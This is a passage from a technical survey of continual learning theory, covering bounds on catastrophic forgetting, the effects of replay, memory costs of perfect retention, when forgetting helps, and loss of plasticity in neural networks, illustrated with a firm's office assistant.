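The predicted trends appeared in experiments on networks with between 100 and 10,000 hidden units. More examples in later tasks reduced forgetting of the first task, because noise in the later data then disturbed the old solution less. Longer training increased forgetting. In a sequence of six tasks, raising the steps per task from 2,000 to 4,000 improved the initial fit to task 1 but left a higher loss on it at the end of the sequence. The proof covers only the almost linear training regime described in the previous section. Taheri and colleagues show that in this regime, penalising weight changes is equivalent to using smaller steps,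 so the penalty doesn't relax the conditions.

### Bounds for any architecture

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* makes a similar split without assuming a particular network. It divides forgetting into a task's generalisation gap just after training on it, the gap on that task after all later tasks, and the rise in its training loss between those two points. Both gaps are small if training is stable, meaning here that changing one training example would barely change the final model.

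For convex losses and small enough steps, each gap is at most 2L²/n times the sum of the learning rates used on that task, where L is an upper bound on the slope of the loss. Later training doesn't appear in this bound, so the bound doesn't grow with the length of the stream. For non-convex losses, later tasks can amplify a small difference. When the condition in the previous section fails, the bound on the later gap becomes N/n, the number of updates per task divided by the number of examples. The paper's experiment on sample size used 3,550 updates per task and between 500 and 4,500 examples, so N/n ranges from 7.1 down to 0.79, while the loss can't exceed 1.

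The rise in training loss depends on whether updates for new tasks also reduce the loss on old ones, and measuring this requires examples from the old tasks. The experiments, on Split CIFAR-100 and a second image benchmark, tested the predicted trends but did not compare the numerical bound with measured forgetting. Letting the learning rate decay across the whole stream kept forgetting close to zero but gave the lowest accuracy, the same problem as with the 10,000-weight linear model.

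Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, used PAC-Bayes theory, which treats the result of learning as a probability distribution over predictors. Let Q be the distribution before the new task and Q′ the distribution after it. For any λ > 0,

old-task error of Q′ ≤ new-task training error of Q′ + KL(Q′‖Q)/λ + (1/λ) ln E[exp(λ(old-task error of h − new-task training error of h))],

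where the expectation is over predictors h drawn from Q. The KL divergence measures how far the new task moved the distribution. The last term measures disagreement between the tasks, and is large if some predictors in Q do much worse on the old task than on the new one.

The new task's data are enough to calculate every part of the bound except the disagreement, which needs fresh examples from the old task. Anyone who has those examples can also measure forgetting directly, so the bound doesn't replace retesting. It is fairly tight, however. After 100 similar classification tasks, the average error was 3.2% and the bound was 5.3%. When the tasks changed abruptly halfway through, the error was 10.2% and the bound was 12.0%. Friedman and Meir also calculated the bound for small convolutional networks on sequences of 80 digit-recognition tasks, where it became tighter as the number of tasks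 grew.

They also studied an idealised learner that weights each predictor by its past performance. If predictors that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, the bound on each task's error doesn't grow with the number of tasks or depend on their order. This assumption is weaker than joint realisability, but it also gives a weaker guarantee. Because the bound includes the average error of untrained predictors, it guarantees only that the learner ends up little worse than an untrained one. The bound shrinks to zero only if the tasks are more strongly correlated.

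### Replaying old examples

Replay, also called rehearsal, means storing some old examples and mixing them into later training. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) proves that a larger store tightens a bound on the total error over all tasks, but not a bound on the error for each task. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024) finds that, in linear models, a larger store reduces both forgetting and error on new data.

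Replaying a small store of examples from earlier tasks can cause more forgetting than replaying none. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Replay can provably increase forgetting* for linear models whose tasks have no noise and share a solution. Forgetting can increase even on average when the learner chooses the stored examples at random.

An example with three weights shows how replay can increase the error on an earlier task. The true weights are (0, 0, 1). Task 1 has the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both with the answer 0. Task 2 has one input, (0.89, 0.32, 0.32), with the answer 0.32. Starting from zero, a learner without replay fits task 2 by moving to (0.28, 0.10, 0.10), which gives a total squared error of 0.09 on task 1. If it replays (1, 0, 0), the first weight must stay at zero, so the other two take the whole correction and the weights become (0, 0.5, 0.5).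 The error on task 1 rises to 0.25. Replaying (0, 1, 0) instead gives an error of 0.10, and replaying both inputs gives zero.

The first of these replays nevertheless brings the weights closer to their true values. It lowers the expected error from 0.90 to 0.50 on fresh inputs spread evenly over all directions. Whether replay helped therefore depends on whether the firm needs accuracy on the old kind of request or on a broader range.

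Other results show limits to replay. *Understanding the Role of Rehearsal Scale in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that in a model with spare weights, more replay can first reduce and then increase error on remembered tasks. It can also raise error on fresh data when tasks are dissimilar. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that even a learner that replays everything can forget an early task if the accumulated noise of later tasks outweighs that task's signal. Learning the tasks with the strongest signals first can reduce this forgetting.

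*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a small language model, with two million parameters, that learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition, one task after another. Replay eliminated forgetting without any stored data. The model generated its own examples and was trained to preserve its earlier predictions on them.

In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025) bound the generalisation gap using the amount of information the weights contain about the training data. Their basic bound is √(2s²I/(b + n)), averaged over the choice of stored examples, where b is the number of stored examples, n is the number of current ones, I is the mutual information between the weights and the data, and s limits the spread of the loss. The mutual information is impractical to estimate for a large network and can be infinite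 for deterministic training.

A second version is easier to compute. Examples are paired, and the model trains on one from each pair, chosen at random. The bound depends on how well the difference between the pair's losses predicts which example the model trained on. If the difference doesn't help predict this, the model hasn't memorised its examples. This version gave non-vacuous bounds for the MNIST digits, even when Wen and colleagues had flipped some labels at random. It also tracked the measured gap in ResNet-50, a much larger image network that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

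The basic bound is tightest with one stored example, which Wen and colleagues take as support for storing few examples. That inference is doubtful because their derivation treats the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all tasks, which is true only if the learner replays everything. With five tasks, 400 stored examples and 1,600 current ones, the current task accounts for 80% of the training loss but only 20% of the average over tasks. A learner could keep the training loss low while doing badly on the old tasks.

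### What each result requires

| Result | Needed to calculate it | Value on real networks |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | True weights of every task and the noise level | None; some trends carry over |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Share of dimensions rotated and share of spare weights | None; some trends carry over |
| Taheri and colleagues | XOR data, sample size, width and training steps | None; guarantee needs impractical widths |
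| *Fine-Grained Analysis* | Limits on the slope and curvature of the loss; gradients on old examples | Trends tested, bound not evaluated |
| Friedman and Meir | Fresh examples from old tasks | Non-vacuous on small networks |
| Wen and colleagues | Training and test losses on old and current tasks | Non-vacuous on MNIST, but see the weighting problem above |

None of these results guarantees performance on a task that has not yet arrived. Lin and colleagues' formula can give the error on a new task, but only if the task's true weights are already known. A guarantee for unseen tasks needs an assumption that connects them to past ones, for example that all tasks come from a single distribution. A later section considers learners trained under that assumption. In March, the firm could use fresh invoices and one of the computable bounds to check what the assistant has retained since January,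 but it would have no bound on the errors that April's software will cause.

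## Whether a lifelong learner should remember everything

Some old skills are no longer useful, although this report has so far counted every loss of one as a failure. The firm dropped its old accounting software in April, so an assistant gains nothing by remembering its menus. Remembering them may also use storage or computing time, or slow down learning the new software.

### The price of perfect retention

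Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, studied a learner that never forgets. Their definition allows any rule for whether a setting of the weights passes a given task, such as "average error below 5%". They call a learner optimal if, for any sequence of tasks from a permitted collection, its weights after each task pass that task and all earlier ones. The learner must also treat two tasks alike if exactly the same weights pass both. Besides its weights, it may carry forward any other information, such as stored examples.

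Each task has a set of weight settings that pass it, and the learner must always find a setting in the overlap of all the sets so far. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, and so probably has no efficient general solution, if the passing sets or their overlaps include every polytope (a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions) or every tropical hypersurface (another family of shapes). They argue that even a linear model meets this condition if passing means getting every training answer right to within a fixed margin. Each example then puts two linear inequalities on the weights, and together these define a polytope. But in this linear case, a learner that has stored all the inequalities can use linear programming to find suitable weights in polynomial time.

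In the second result, Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner must have perfect memory under certain conditions. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct, from what it has stored, at least one member of every group of equivalent weight settings that still passes every task so far. Two settings are equivalent if they pass exactly the same tasks. The result holds if, for each group, there is a permitted task that only that group passes. That task could come next, and a learner that had lost track of the group would fail it. A more general version replaces the single task with a series of tasks that only that group passes in full. However, it also requires that the settings the learner reconstructs all pass every task so far, and that their number only shrinks over time.

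The definition of an optimal learner, read literally, requires it to succeed even when two tasks share no solution, which is impossible. The results make more sense if the learner only has to find a common solution when one exists. A learner can have perfect memory without storing every example. In the linear models of the earlier sections, about d² numbers describe all the remaining solutions, however many tasks the learner has seen.

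Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, study how many bits of memory a learner needs to carry between tasks. Their learner meets k tasks in turn and can draw unlimited examples from the current task, but can carry only a limited number of bits to the next. At the end, with probability at least 99%, it must produce one predictor whose error is at most ε on every task. The tasks are jointly realisable, meaning that one rule from a known class fits them all. The class has VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination, and each input takes b bits to store.

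For any ε up to 1%, and for b larger than a constant times log(kd/ε), Chen and colleagues prove that there are classes for which every learner needs memory of the order of

kdb/ε bits.

Writing down the correct rule takes only about db bits. With 12 tasks and an error of 1%, the learner therefore needs about 1,200 times as much memory as the rule itself, ignoring constant factors. This is no better than training a separate learner for each task. The bound holds even if the final predictor may lie outside the class, as a neural network's usually does.

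A simplified version of their construction shows what the assistant has to remember. Suppose twelve departments each have a list of approved suppliers. In the first twelve tasks the assistant sees only invoices from approved suppliers, one department at a time, so approving everything is correct. The thirteenth task contains only invoices that one department must reject. The assistant needs that department's list, and since it couldn't know in advance which list it would need, it had to keep all twelve. Memorising the rejected suppliers instead doesn't help, because there are too many of them.

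The learner needs much less memory if it can go through the whole sequence more than once. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs about (k/ε)^(2/c) · db bits, ignoring factors polynomial in c and log(k/ε). For k/ε = 1,200, (k/ε)^(2/c) is about 35 with four passes and 4 with ten. The algorithm combines several predictors, and on each pass it gives more weight to the examples that earlier predictors got wrong. A learner whose predictor must belong to the class saves far less memory and can still need about kdb/(c³ε) bits.

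### The case for discarding

Both results describe the worst case, and both take it for granted that the learner should succeed on every past task. The case for deliberate forgetting rejects that goal. It rests on four premises:

- The learner has limited computing power and memory.
- Some of what it has learned no longer helps it predict what comes next.
- What counts is how well it performs from now on.
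- It can tell, at least roughly, which knowledge it will need again.

If all four are true, a good learner discards some of what it knows to make room for something more useful.

In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) defend the first premise by considering a learner with unlimited resources, which could retrain from scratch on its whole history after every new example. It would never need to forget, and it would avoid the gradual loss of the ability to learn that the next section describes. A real learner can't keep doing this, because its history grows while its computation per step is fixed.

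They turn the third premise into an objective, which is to maximise average reward over an unlimited lifetime within a limit on computation. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, restate it for a finite life of T steps as the average lifelong error:

ALE = (1/T) Σ E[ℓ(π_n, o_{n+1})], summed over n = 1, …, T.

Here π_n is what the learner would do after n steps, o_{n+1} is the next observation, and ℓ measures the error. The learner is always tested on an observation it hasn't seen yet, drawn from the current source. The sum doesn't include errors on tasks that never return, so forgetting the old accounting software doesn't increase it.

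Forgetting something that recurs can do little harm if the learner can relearn it quickly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but soon relearns it for a year-long project. A learner can also gain by predicting what will recur, such as questions about ice cream in summer.

Forgetting can help even when the world's rules are fixed. In another of their examples, electricity prices follow one pattern in each of two seasons. A large model eventually learns both patterns and can stop learning. A model too small to hold both does better by relearning each pattern when its season arrives.

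### Agents that never stop learning

So whether learning should ever end depends on the learner as well as the world. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) makes this dependence explicit. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Abel and colleagues choose a set of base behaviours, called a basis, such as everything a given network can do with fixed weights. They describe any agent built on that network as switching between base behaviours in response to experience. They call an agent a continual learner if it never settles on one base behaviour for good.

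Informally, a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning. Formally, let e be the environment, v the measure of performance, Λ the set of available agents and Λ_B the basis. The problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if every agent in Λ that maximises v in e is a continual learning agent relative to Λ_B.

Their demonstration used ten versions of a small simulated world. At each step, there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that the world would switch to another version without warning. Over 250 runs, an agent with a constant learning rate earned more reward on average than one whose learning rate shrank to zero.

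Whether a problem counts as continual can depend on the choice of basis. If the basis in the electricity example includes a behaviour that checks the calendar and applies the right seasonal pattern, the best agent can settle on it, and the problem is no longer continual. Abel and colleagues accept this but argue that the available hardware and the choice of network usually leave designers with few plausible bases.

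An agent that never stops learning doesn't have to forget anything. For example, the assistant could keep every record since January and still be learning in December. The definition therefore supports continued updating, but how much the agent should remember needs a separate argument.

### When old data get in the way

Lanzillotta and colleagues compare two extreme learners. Joint task learning (JTL) carries its weights from task to task and trains on a mixture of all the data so far, in which each task's share is proportional to its length. Independent task learning (ITL) resets its weights at the start of each task and trains only on the current data. Both make the same number of updates with the same amount of data per update. The comparison doesn't limit how much old data the joint learner can store, so if it does worse, a lack of storage isn't the reason.

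The transfer efficiency on task k is the amount by which joint training lowers the average error on that task:

TE_k = ALE_k(ITL) − ALE_k(JTL).

Two quantities determine it. If the task went on forever, each learner would settle at some long-run error. The instability, I_k, is the joint learner's long-run error minus the independent learner's. It is positive when old data keep pulling the joint learner away from the best solution to the current task. The transient error, δ_k, is a learner's average error above its own long-run level while it is still settling. From these definitions,

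TE_k = −I_k + δ_k(ITL) − δ_k(JTL).

Joint training usually has the smaller transient error, because it doesn't start from nothing. But this advantage is mostly used up early in the task, while instability costs the same at every step. If all tasks last N steps and the average instability Ī is positive, there is a critical task duration beyond which starting afresh gives the lower error:

N_max = (Δ(ITL) − Δ(JTL)) / Ī,

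where Δ is a learner's total transient error over a task, averaged across tasks. The proof requires only that this total grows more slowly than N, which is true if the learner converges.

Suppose a firm adopts new software, and an assistant that starts from scratch makes 30 more mistakes while adapting to it than one trained on all past months. Once both have adapted, the assistant trained on past months makes one extra mistake per 100 requests because of outdated habits. The critical duration is 30/0.01, or 3,000 requests. If the new software stays in use for longer than that, the firm would have done better to start from scratch.

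If all the tasks share a solution, old data cause no such lasting harm. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that instability is then zero for quadratic losses with equal noise in every task. Most guarantees against forgetting assume a shared solution, a condition called joint realisability, so they don't cover the case in which remembering is a handicap.

### A worked case

The critical duration has a closed form for a linear model with squared error whose best weights drift as a random walk, taking one random step between tasks. As the number of tasks grows, it approaches

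N_max = 3γσ² / (2η · Tr(Σ_x Σ_Δ)),

where η is the learning rate, γ the smallest curvature of the loss, Σ_x the covariance of the inputs, Σ_Δ the covariance of the drift, and σ² = Tr(Σ_Δ) the mean squared length of one step of the walk. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, this simplifies to 3/(2η). With a learning rate of 0.01, the critical duration is 150 training steps.

In this simple case, the best weights after k tasks lie at an expected squared distance of kσ² from where they began. A learner reset to that starting point has an initial excess loss of kσ²/2. Each training step multiplies this by (1 − η)², so the total over the task is about kσ²/(4η). The joint learner's target is the average of all past solutions, which lies at an expected squared distance of about kσ²/3 from the current one, so its excess loss is kσ²/6 at every step. The two learners' total excess losses are equal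 after 3/(2η) steps. Both totals are proportional to kσ², so faster drift doesn't change the critical duration.

Without the reset, old data would become a handicap much sooner. A learner that keeps its weights but trains only on new data starts each task near the previous solution. If it fitted the previous task completely, it must make up a drift of σ² instead of kσ², while its instability relative to the joint learner stays the same.

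### Experiments on images and robot tasks

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the two learners on three benchmarks. CLEAR contains photographs of ten classes of objects whose appearance changes gradually between 2004 and 2014. MD5 is a sequence of five unrelated image datasets. MT10 has ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, presented here from easy to hard. Scores are accuracy for the images and success rate for the robot, averaged over all of training.

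| Benchmark | Steps per task | Independent | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 3,000 | 46.5% | 68.1% |
| MD5 | 3,000 | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| MT10 | 500 | 51.4% | 27.4% |

Old data helped when the world changed gradually and hurt when the tasks had little in common. The reported spread around each MT10 score was more than 30 percentage points.

Longer tasks reduced the benefit of old data, as predicted. With 12,000 steps per task on CLEAR, the independent learner reached 64.1% and the joint learner 73.2%. The estimated instability was by then indistinguishable from zero, so the theory predicts that the gap will keep shrinking but never reverse. On MD5 and MT10, joint training was already worse at the shortest duration tested, so none of the three benchmarks showed the switch from help to harm that defines the critical duration.

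In a more controlled test, Lanzillotta and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images between tasks by scrambling a central patch of pixels or by reassigning 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Larger changes lowered transfer efficiency by roughly the same amount at every task length, as the formula predicts. Reassigning labels caused more instability than scrambling pixels, because the same image then had conflicting labels in different tasks.

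The critical duration depends on how the model is parametrised as well as on the data. In simulations with deep linear networks, two ways of parametrising the same set of functions gave instabilities that differed by several orders of magnitude. A firm therefore could not work out how long its assistant should rely on old data by studying only the requests it receives.

The benchmarks also omit the most practical alternative, a learner that keeps its weights and trains only on new data. Lanzillotta and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Part of joint training's lead on CLEAR may therefore come from not having to start again rather than from training on the old photographs.

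### Choosing what to remember

Joint learning amounts to a guess that future tasks will resemble the whole of the past, and independent learning to a guess that only the current task is informative. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose making the guess explicit, with a rule that turns the history so far into a predicted source of data on which the learner trains. They connect such guesses to work on predictable sequences by Rakhlin and Sridharan, who showed that an online learner with a useful guess about its next loss can achieve lower regret than the worst-case guarantees.

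Their first example is the window algorithm, which trains on the last W tasks and keeps its weights between them. A window of one task gives ordinary continued training on new data, and an unlimited window gives joint learning. They derive the best window for three kinds of change:

- If the tasks' solutions stay within a fixed region, drawn from one distribution, the best window is unlimited.
- If the solutions move steadily in one direction, the best window is one task.
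- If they drift as a random walk, the best window is usually somewhere in between.

In the random walk, a longer window makes the learner lag further behind the current solution, which raises its error at every step. But it also makes the learner's target change less between tasks, so there is less to relearn when a task begins. Longer tasks leave more time to relearn, so shorter windows work better for them. In simulations, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 tasks at ten steps, 2 at 100 steps and 1 at 1,000 steps. With these settings, the window algorithm matched or beat both extremes every time.

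However, the learner must know how the world drifts to choose W, and a window that worked well can become unsuitable if the drift changes. A window also treats recent experience as the most relevant, which is wrong for seasonal work. The firm closes its annual accounts every December, and an assistant that trains only on the last six months will have dropped last year's closing by the time it needs it. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest richer rules, such as learning which old examples to replay, but don't test any.

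### Rare but vital knowledge

An assistant judged by its average lifelong error can score better by forgetting how to handle a rare emergency, such as the fraudulent transfer instruction in the first section. Suppose one request in 100,000 is such an emergency. Forgetting how to recognise it raises the average error by at most 0.001 percentage points. If the freed capacity lowers the error on ordinary requests by 0.01 percentage points, the average lifelong error falls overall.

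The firm could change the loss to count a successful fraud as 1,000 ordinary mistakes. Forgetting would then add a full percentage point to the loss, and keeping the knowledge would clearly be better. But someone would have to foresee the emergency and decide how heavily to weight it. A learner that decides for itself what to keep has almost no evidence about events it has met once or never.

Quick relearning doesn't help here either, because the first mistake can't be undone. Averaging performance over an unlimited lifetime can also hide such failures. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that performs very badly for its first 10,000 steps can have the same long-run average as one that doesn't. Lanzillotta and colleagues chose a finite lifetime partly for this reason.

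Another option is to replace the average with a risk-averse measure, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their frequency alone would. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) treats the performance measure in Abel and colleagues' definition as the risk-neutral case of a broader family that includes risk-averse ones. A risk-averse measure could justify keeping an emergency procedure that an agent maximising the average would discard, but using it still requires some estimate of how likely and how bad the emergency is.

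Lanzillotta and colleagues prove only that remembering everything is not always optimal for real-time performance. They say that robustness or worst-case performance may call for a different strategy, and they regard joint training as the right standard where memory matters for its own sake.

Storing knowledge separately from training on it removes part of the conflict. Old data hold the joint learner back because they take up a share of every update and pull its weights towards a compromise between old and new data. An assistant that keeps a written fraud procedure in an external file avoids both problems. It must still recognise when the procedure applies, and someone has to remove outdated entries. But for a few vital procedures, these are much smaller problems than losing them.

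### What continual learning needs from feedback

In *Position*, published in June 2026, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi apply Abel and colleagues' definition to systems already in use. They call a deployment "measurable" if the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal after release. They argue that any such deployment is a continual learning problem. The agent's own actions change what it meets next, its surroundings change for other reasons, people revise its goals, and it meets situations its training never covered. The argument doesn't cover a program that has solved checkers, because such a program has nothing left to learn.

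Their evidence includes two commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions, with a new round of data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours. An updated version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learns from the results of matching drivers with passengers, and credited it with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

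Both companies get frequent feedback soon after each action. Behdin and colleagues limit their position to cases where the reward signal exists and can be trusted. They acknowledge that feedback may be rare or late, and that a worn sensor can corrupt what an agent learns. Even plentiful feedback may measure the wrong thing. A programmer can accept a suggestion that contains a bug, and the agent will learn to make more like it.

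They also answer the objection that a fixed, thoroughly tested policy is safer. They reply that a fixed policy either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This is a good argument for updating deployed systems, but it doesn't show that an agent should decide for itself when to update. The firm could retrain its assistant every month and test each version before release. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for when the learner misbehaves. They warn that average reward can mislead when failures are irreversible, and that agents may treat rare disasters as impossible.

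The office assistant learns within minutes whether a manager has accepted a meeting time, but it may not learn for months that a payment was fraudulent. If nobody notices the fraud, the payment will look like a success. Feedback is therefore more reliable for routine work, where forgetting does little harm and relearning is quick, than for the rare cases where a mistake could ruin the firm.

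## Loss of the ability to learn

After long training, a network can become worse at learning new tasks than a fresh network of the same design. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It can happen even when the network keeps its old skills, so it is distinct from forgetting. An assistant with this problem might close the December accounts perfectly but need far more examples than a new assistant to learn October's expense rules.

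A network can decline in trainability, the ability to reduce the error on a new task's training data, or in generalisability, the ability to do well on unseen data from that task. A network that can't fit its training data can't generalise from it, but *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) explains that a network may keep fitting new data without carrying the gains over to unseen examples. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, cite an early finding by Ash and Adams that networks starting from trained weights fitted new data faster than fresh networks but generalised worse. A firm that monitored only the training error would mistake this for an improvement.

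### The 2024 demonstration

Psychologists described the problem around 2000, before the rise of deep learning. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They paired up the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to make a long sequence of two-way tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. About half a million pairs are possible, so the sequence could run for thousands of tasks without getting harder. On early tasks, their convolutional networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, accuracy had fallen to near or below that of a linear classifier at every learning rate shown.

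In a second experiment, a network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time. It kept training on all the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and after all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

The most extreme failure occurred in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant learned to walk on a floor with constant friction. Its reward rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The environment never changed, but an agent's behaviour affects the data it receives, so that data changes as the agent learns.

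Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but also gives a few little-used units new random weights. It tracks the usefulness of each unit i with a running average,

uᵢ ← 0.99 uᵢ + 0.01 |hᵢ| Σₖ |wᵢₖ|,

where hᵢ is the unit's output and wᵢₖ is the weight that carries it to unit k in the next layer. From time to time, the algorithm picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, draws new incoming weights for it and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already computes. The unit is then exempt from replacement for a set number of updates, because its score also starts at zero. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates, and this eliminated the loss of plasticity.

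Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting plasticity requires adding a random component to gradient descent. Their ImageNet results don't fully support this. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and involves no randomness, kept the network improving over at least 5,000 tasks. The case for randomness is stronger on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. There the penalty only slowed the decline, while adding small random changes to the weights almost stopped it.

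### What changes inside the network

The learning algorithm is the same on the first task and the thousandth, so the cause must be in the weights. Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompanied the decline on the scrambled digits.

More units became inactive. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens on every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero and the unit stops learning. Up to 25% of units became inactive in this way over 800 tasks, and about 60% did with Adam, a widely used optimiser.

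The weights also grew. Large weights can make the loss surface steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so a learning rate low enough to be stable in the steep directions makes little progress in the flat ones.

Finally, the units became redundant. The effective rank of a layer measures how many independent features it provides. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the layer's outputs as a share of their sum. Four equally strong features give an effective rank of 4. If one feature has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is only 1.2. A new task that needs the weak features then starts at a disadvantage.

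*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proposes a common cause of plasticity loss. As plasticity declines, most eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss function's second derivatives, shrink towards zero, so the loss function becomes nearly flat in most directions. A penalty to prevent this matched or beat existing remedies on several benchmarks. However, earlier single explanations have had exceptions. In Dohare and colleagues' tests, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, worsened plasticity even though the number of inactive units, weight size and effective rank stayed about the same as in ordinary training.

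### Why gradient descent can get stuck

None of this explains why further training doesn't repair the damage. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, answer with the theory of dynamical systems. They look for a set M of weight settings on which the gradient always points along the set:

∇L(θ) ∈ T_θM for every θ in M,

where T_θM contains the directions that stay within M at θ. Training by infinitesimally small gradient steps can enter such a set but never leave it. If M is flat, ordinary gradient descent can't leave it either.

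They prove that two kinds of unit create flat traps. Frozen units are inactive or saturated on every input, so their incoming weights never change. Cloned units have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so they produce the same output, receive the same error signal and change in the same way. A layer of 100 units made up of 50 cloned pairs will behave like a layer of 50 units, whatever the next task is. The proof also covers units whose individual weights differ, if certain sums of weights match.

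Ordinary training pushes networks towards these traps. Late in training, a network tends to represent all examples of a class almost identically, which helps it generalise on a fixed task but makes many units nearly identical to one another. Joudaki and colleagues also show that units separate their inputs more strongly as they approach saturation, so pressure for diverse features can freeze the units.

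The theorem applies to exact clones and fully frozen units, but real networks usually only come close to these states. Whether they then become trapped depends on whether small differences between units grow or shrink, which the theory doesn't determine. In experiments, the traps were often unstable. One step of gradient noise, at 1% of the gradient's size, was enough to start an escape in simple networks, although vision transformers didn't move far after escaping. In another test, a declining network recovered when Joudaki and colleagues switched it to continual backpropagation halfway through five million examples. This agrees with the observation in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) that plasticity loss need not be permanent. It is still unknown whether a recovered network can find solutions as good as those of a fresh one.

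### Predicting whether a network can still learn

A firm would like to detect the problem before the assistant has to learn something important. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, define what such a test should predict. Their k-step gain is the share of the loss on a new task that k training steps are expected to remove:

G⁽ᵏ⁾ = (L(θ₀) − E[L(θₖ)]) / L(θ₀).

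They prove that a high rank doesn't guarantee any gain. In a version of their example with 100 inputs, the network represents 98 inputs by distinct features and has no active units for the other two. Its effective rank is high, at 98. But the new task has non-zero answers only for those other two inputs, so the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing. A randomly initialised network, if wide enough, very probably removes nearly all the loss in one step.

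Any measure that ignores the answers can miss this kind of failure. Wang and colleagues therefore propose "optimization readiness", which uses the gradient on the new task:

OR = (‖g‖² / L) · ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V),

where g is the average gradient and V is the variance of the gradient between small batches of data. The first factor is large if the gradient is strong relative to the remaining loss, and the second is close to 1 if the batches agree. If β limits how fast the gradient can change, one step with a suitable learning rate gives a gain of at least OR/(4β).

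The measure was tested on pairs of networks saved at different points in training, to see how often it picked the more trainable of the two. When trainability was judged by one-step gain, the measure was right 99% of the time on a slowly changing regression problem and 91% of the time on scrambled digits. Effective rank was right 70% and 86% of the time, respectively. The share of active units was right 35% of the time on the digits, worse than guessing.

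These networks had at most three hidden layers of 100 units. The measure also needs labelled examples from the new task, so the firm could not use it in March to predict whether the assistant can learn April's software. Once the first labelled requests arrive, the measure could help the firm choose between updating the current assistant and starting again from an older version.

### Gradual change

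Most of these experiments switch tasks abruptly. Liu and Mou tested whether the abruptness itself causes networks to lose the ability to learn. In one benchmark, a small network memorised random labels for digit images, and every new task reassigned the labels. Its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. They then added intermediate stages between tasks, blending the old labels into a uniform mixture of all labels and then the mixture into the new labels. In a second benchmark, a one-layer language model learned a series of ciphers, and at each change they raised the share of examples from the new cipher step by step.

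When tasks changed abruptly, performance dropped sharply after 20 labelling tasks and after 12 ciphers. Spreading each change over two steps helped somewhat, and spreading it over 50 kept performance stable throughout. The cipher scores were measured on unseen examples, so gradual change preserved generalisability as well as trainability.

Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a slowly moving solution indefinitely. They assume that the new loss at weights x equals the old loss at Wx, where W is a matrix close to the identity. Each new task then has an equally good solution near the old one. This explains why small steps help, but the assumption rules out much of what makes real change difficult.

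Gradual change doesn't fully protect a network from losing the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues tested tiny networks on a regression problem in which one input bit flipped at a time, and the error eventually rose with all six types of unit they tried. Gradual change doesn't prevent forgetting either. In the earlier linear model, forgetting was nearly total when the tasks turned slowly in one direction.

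### Language models and scale

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) studies eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the embedding tables. Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and then repeated the cycle with fresh samples. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured the area under its loss curve, which is smaller if the model learns faster, and then discarded the copy.

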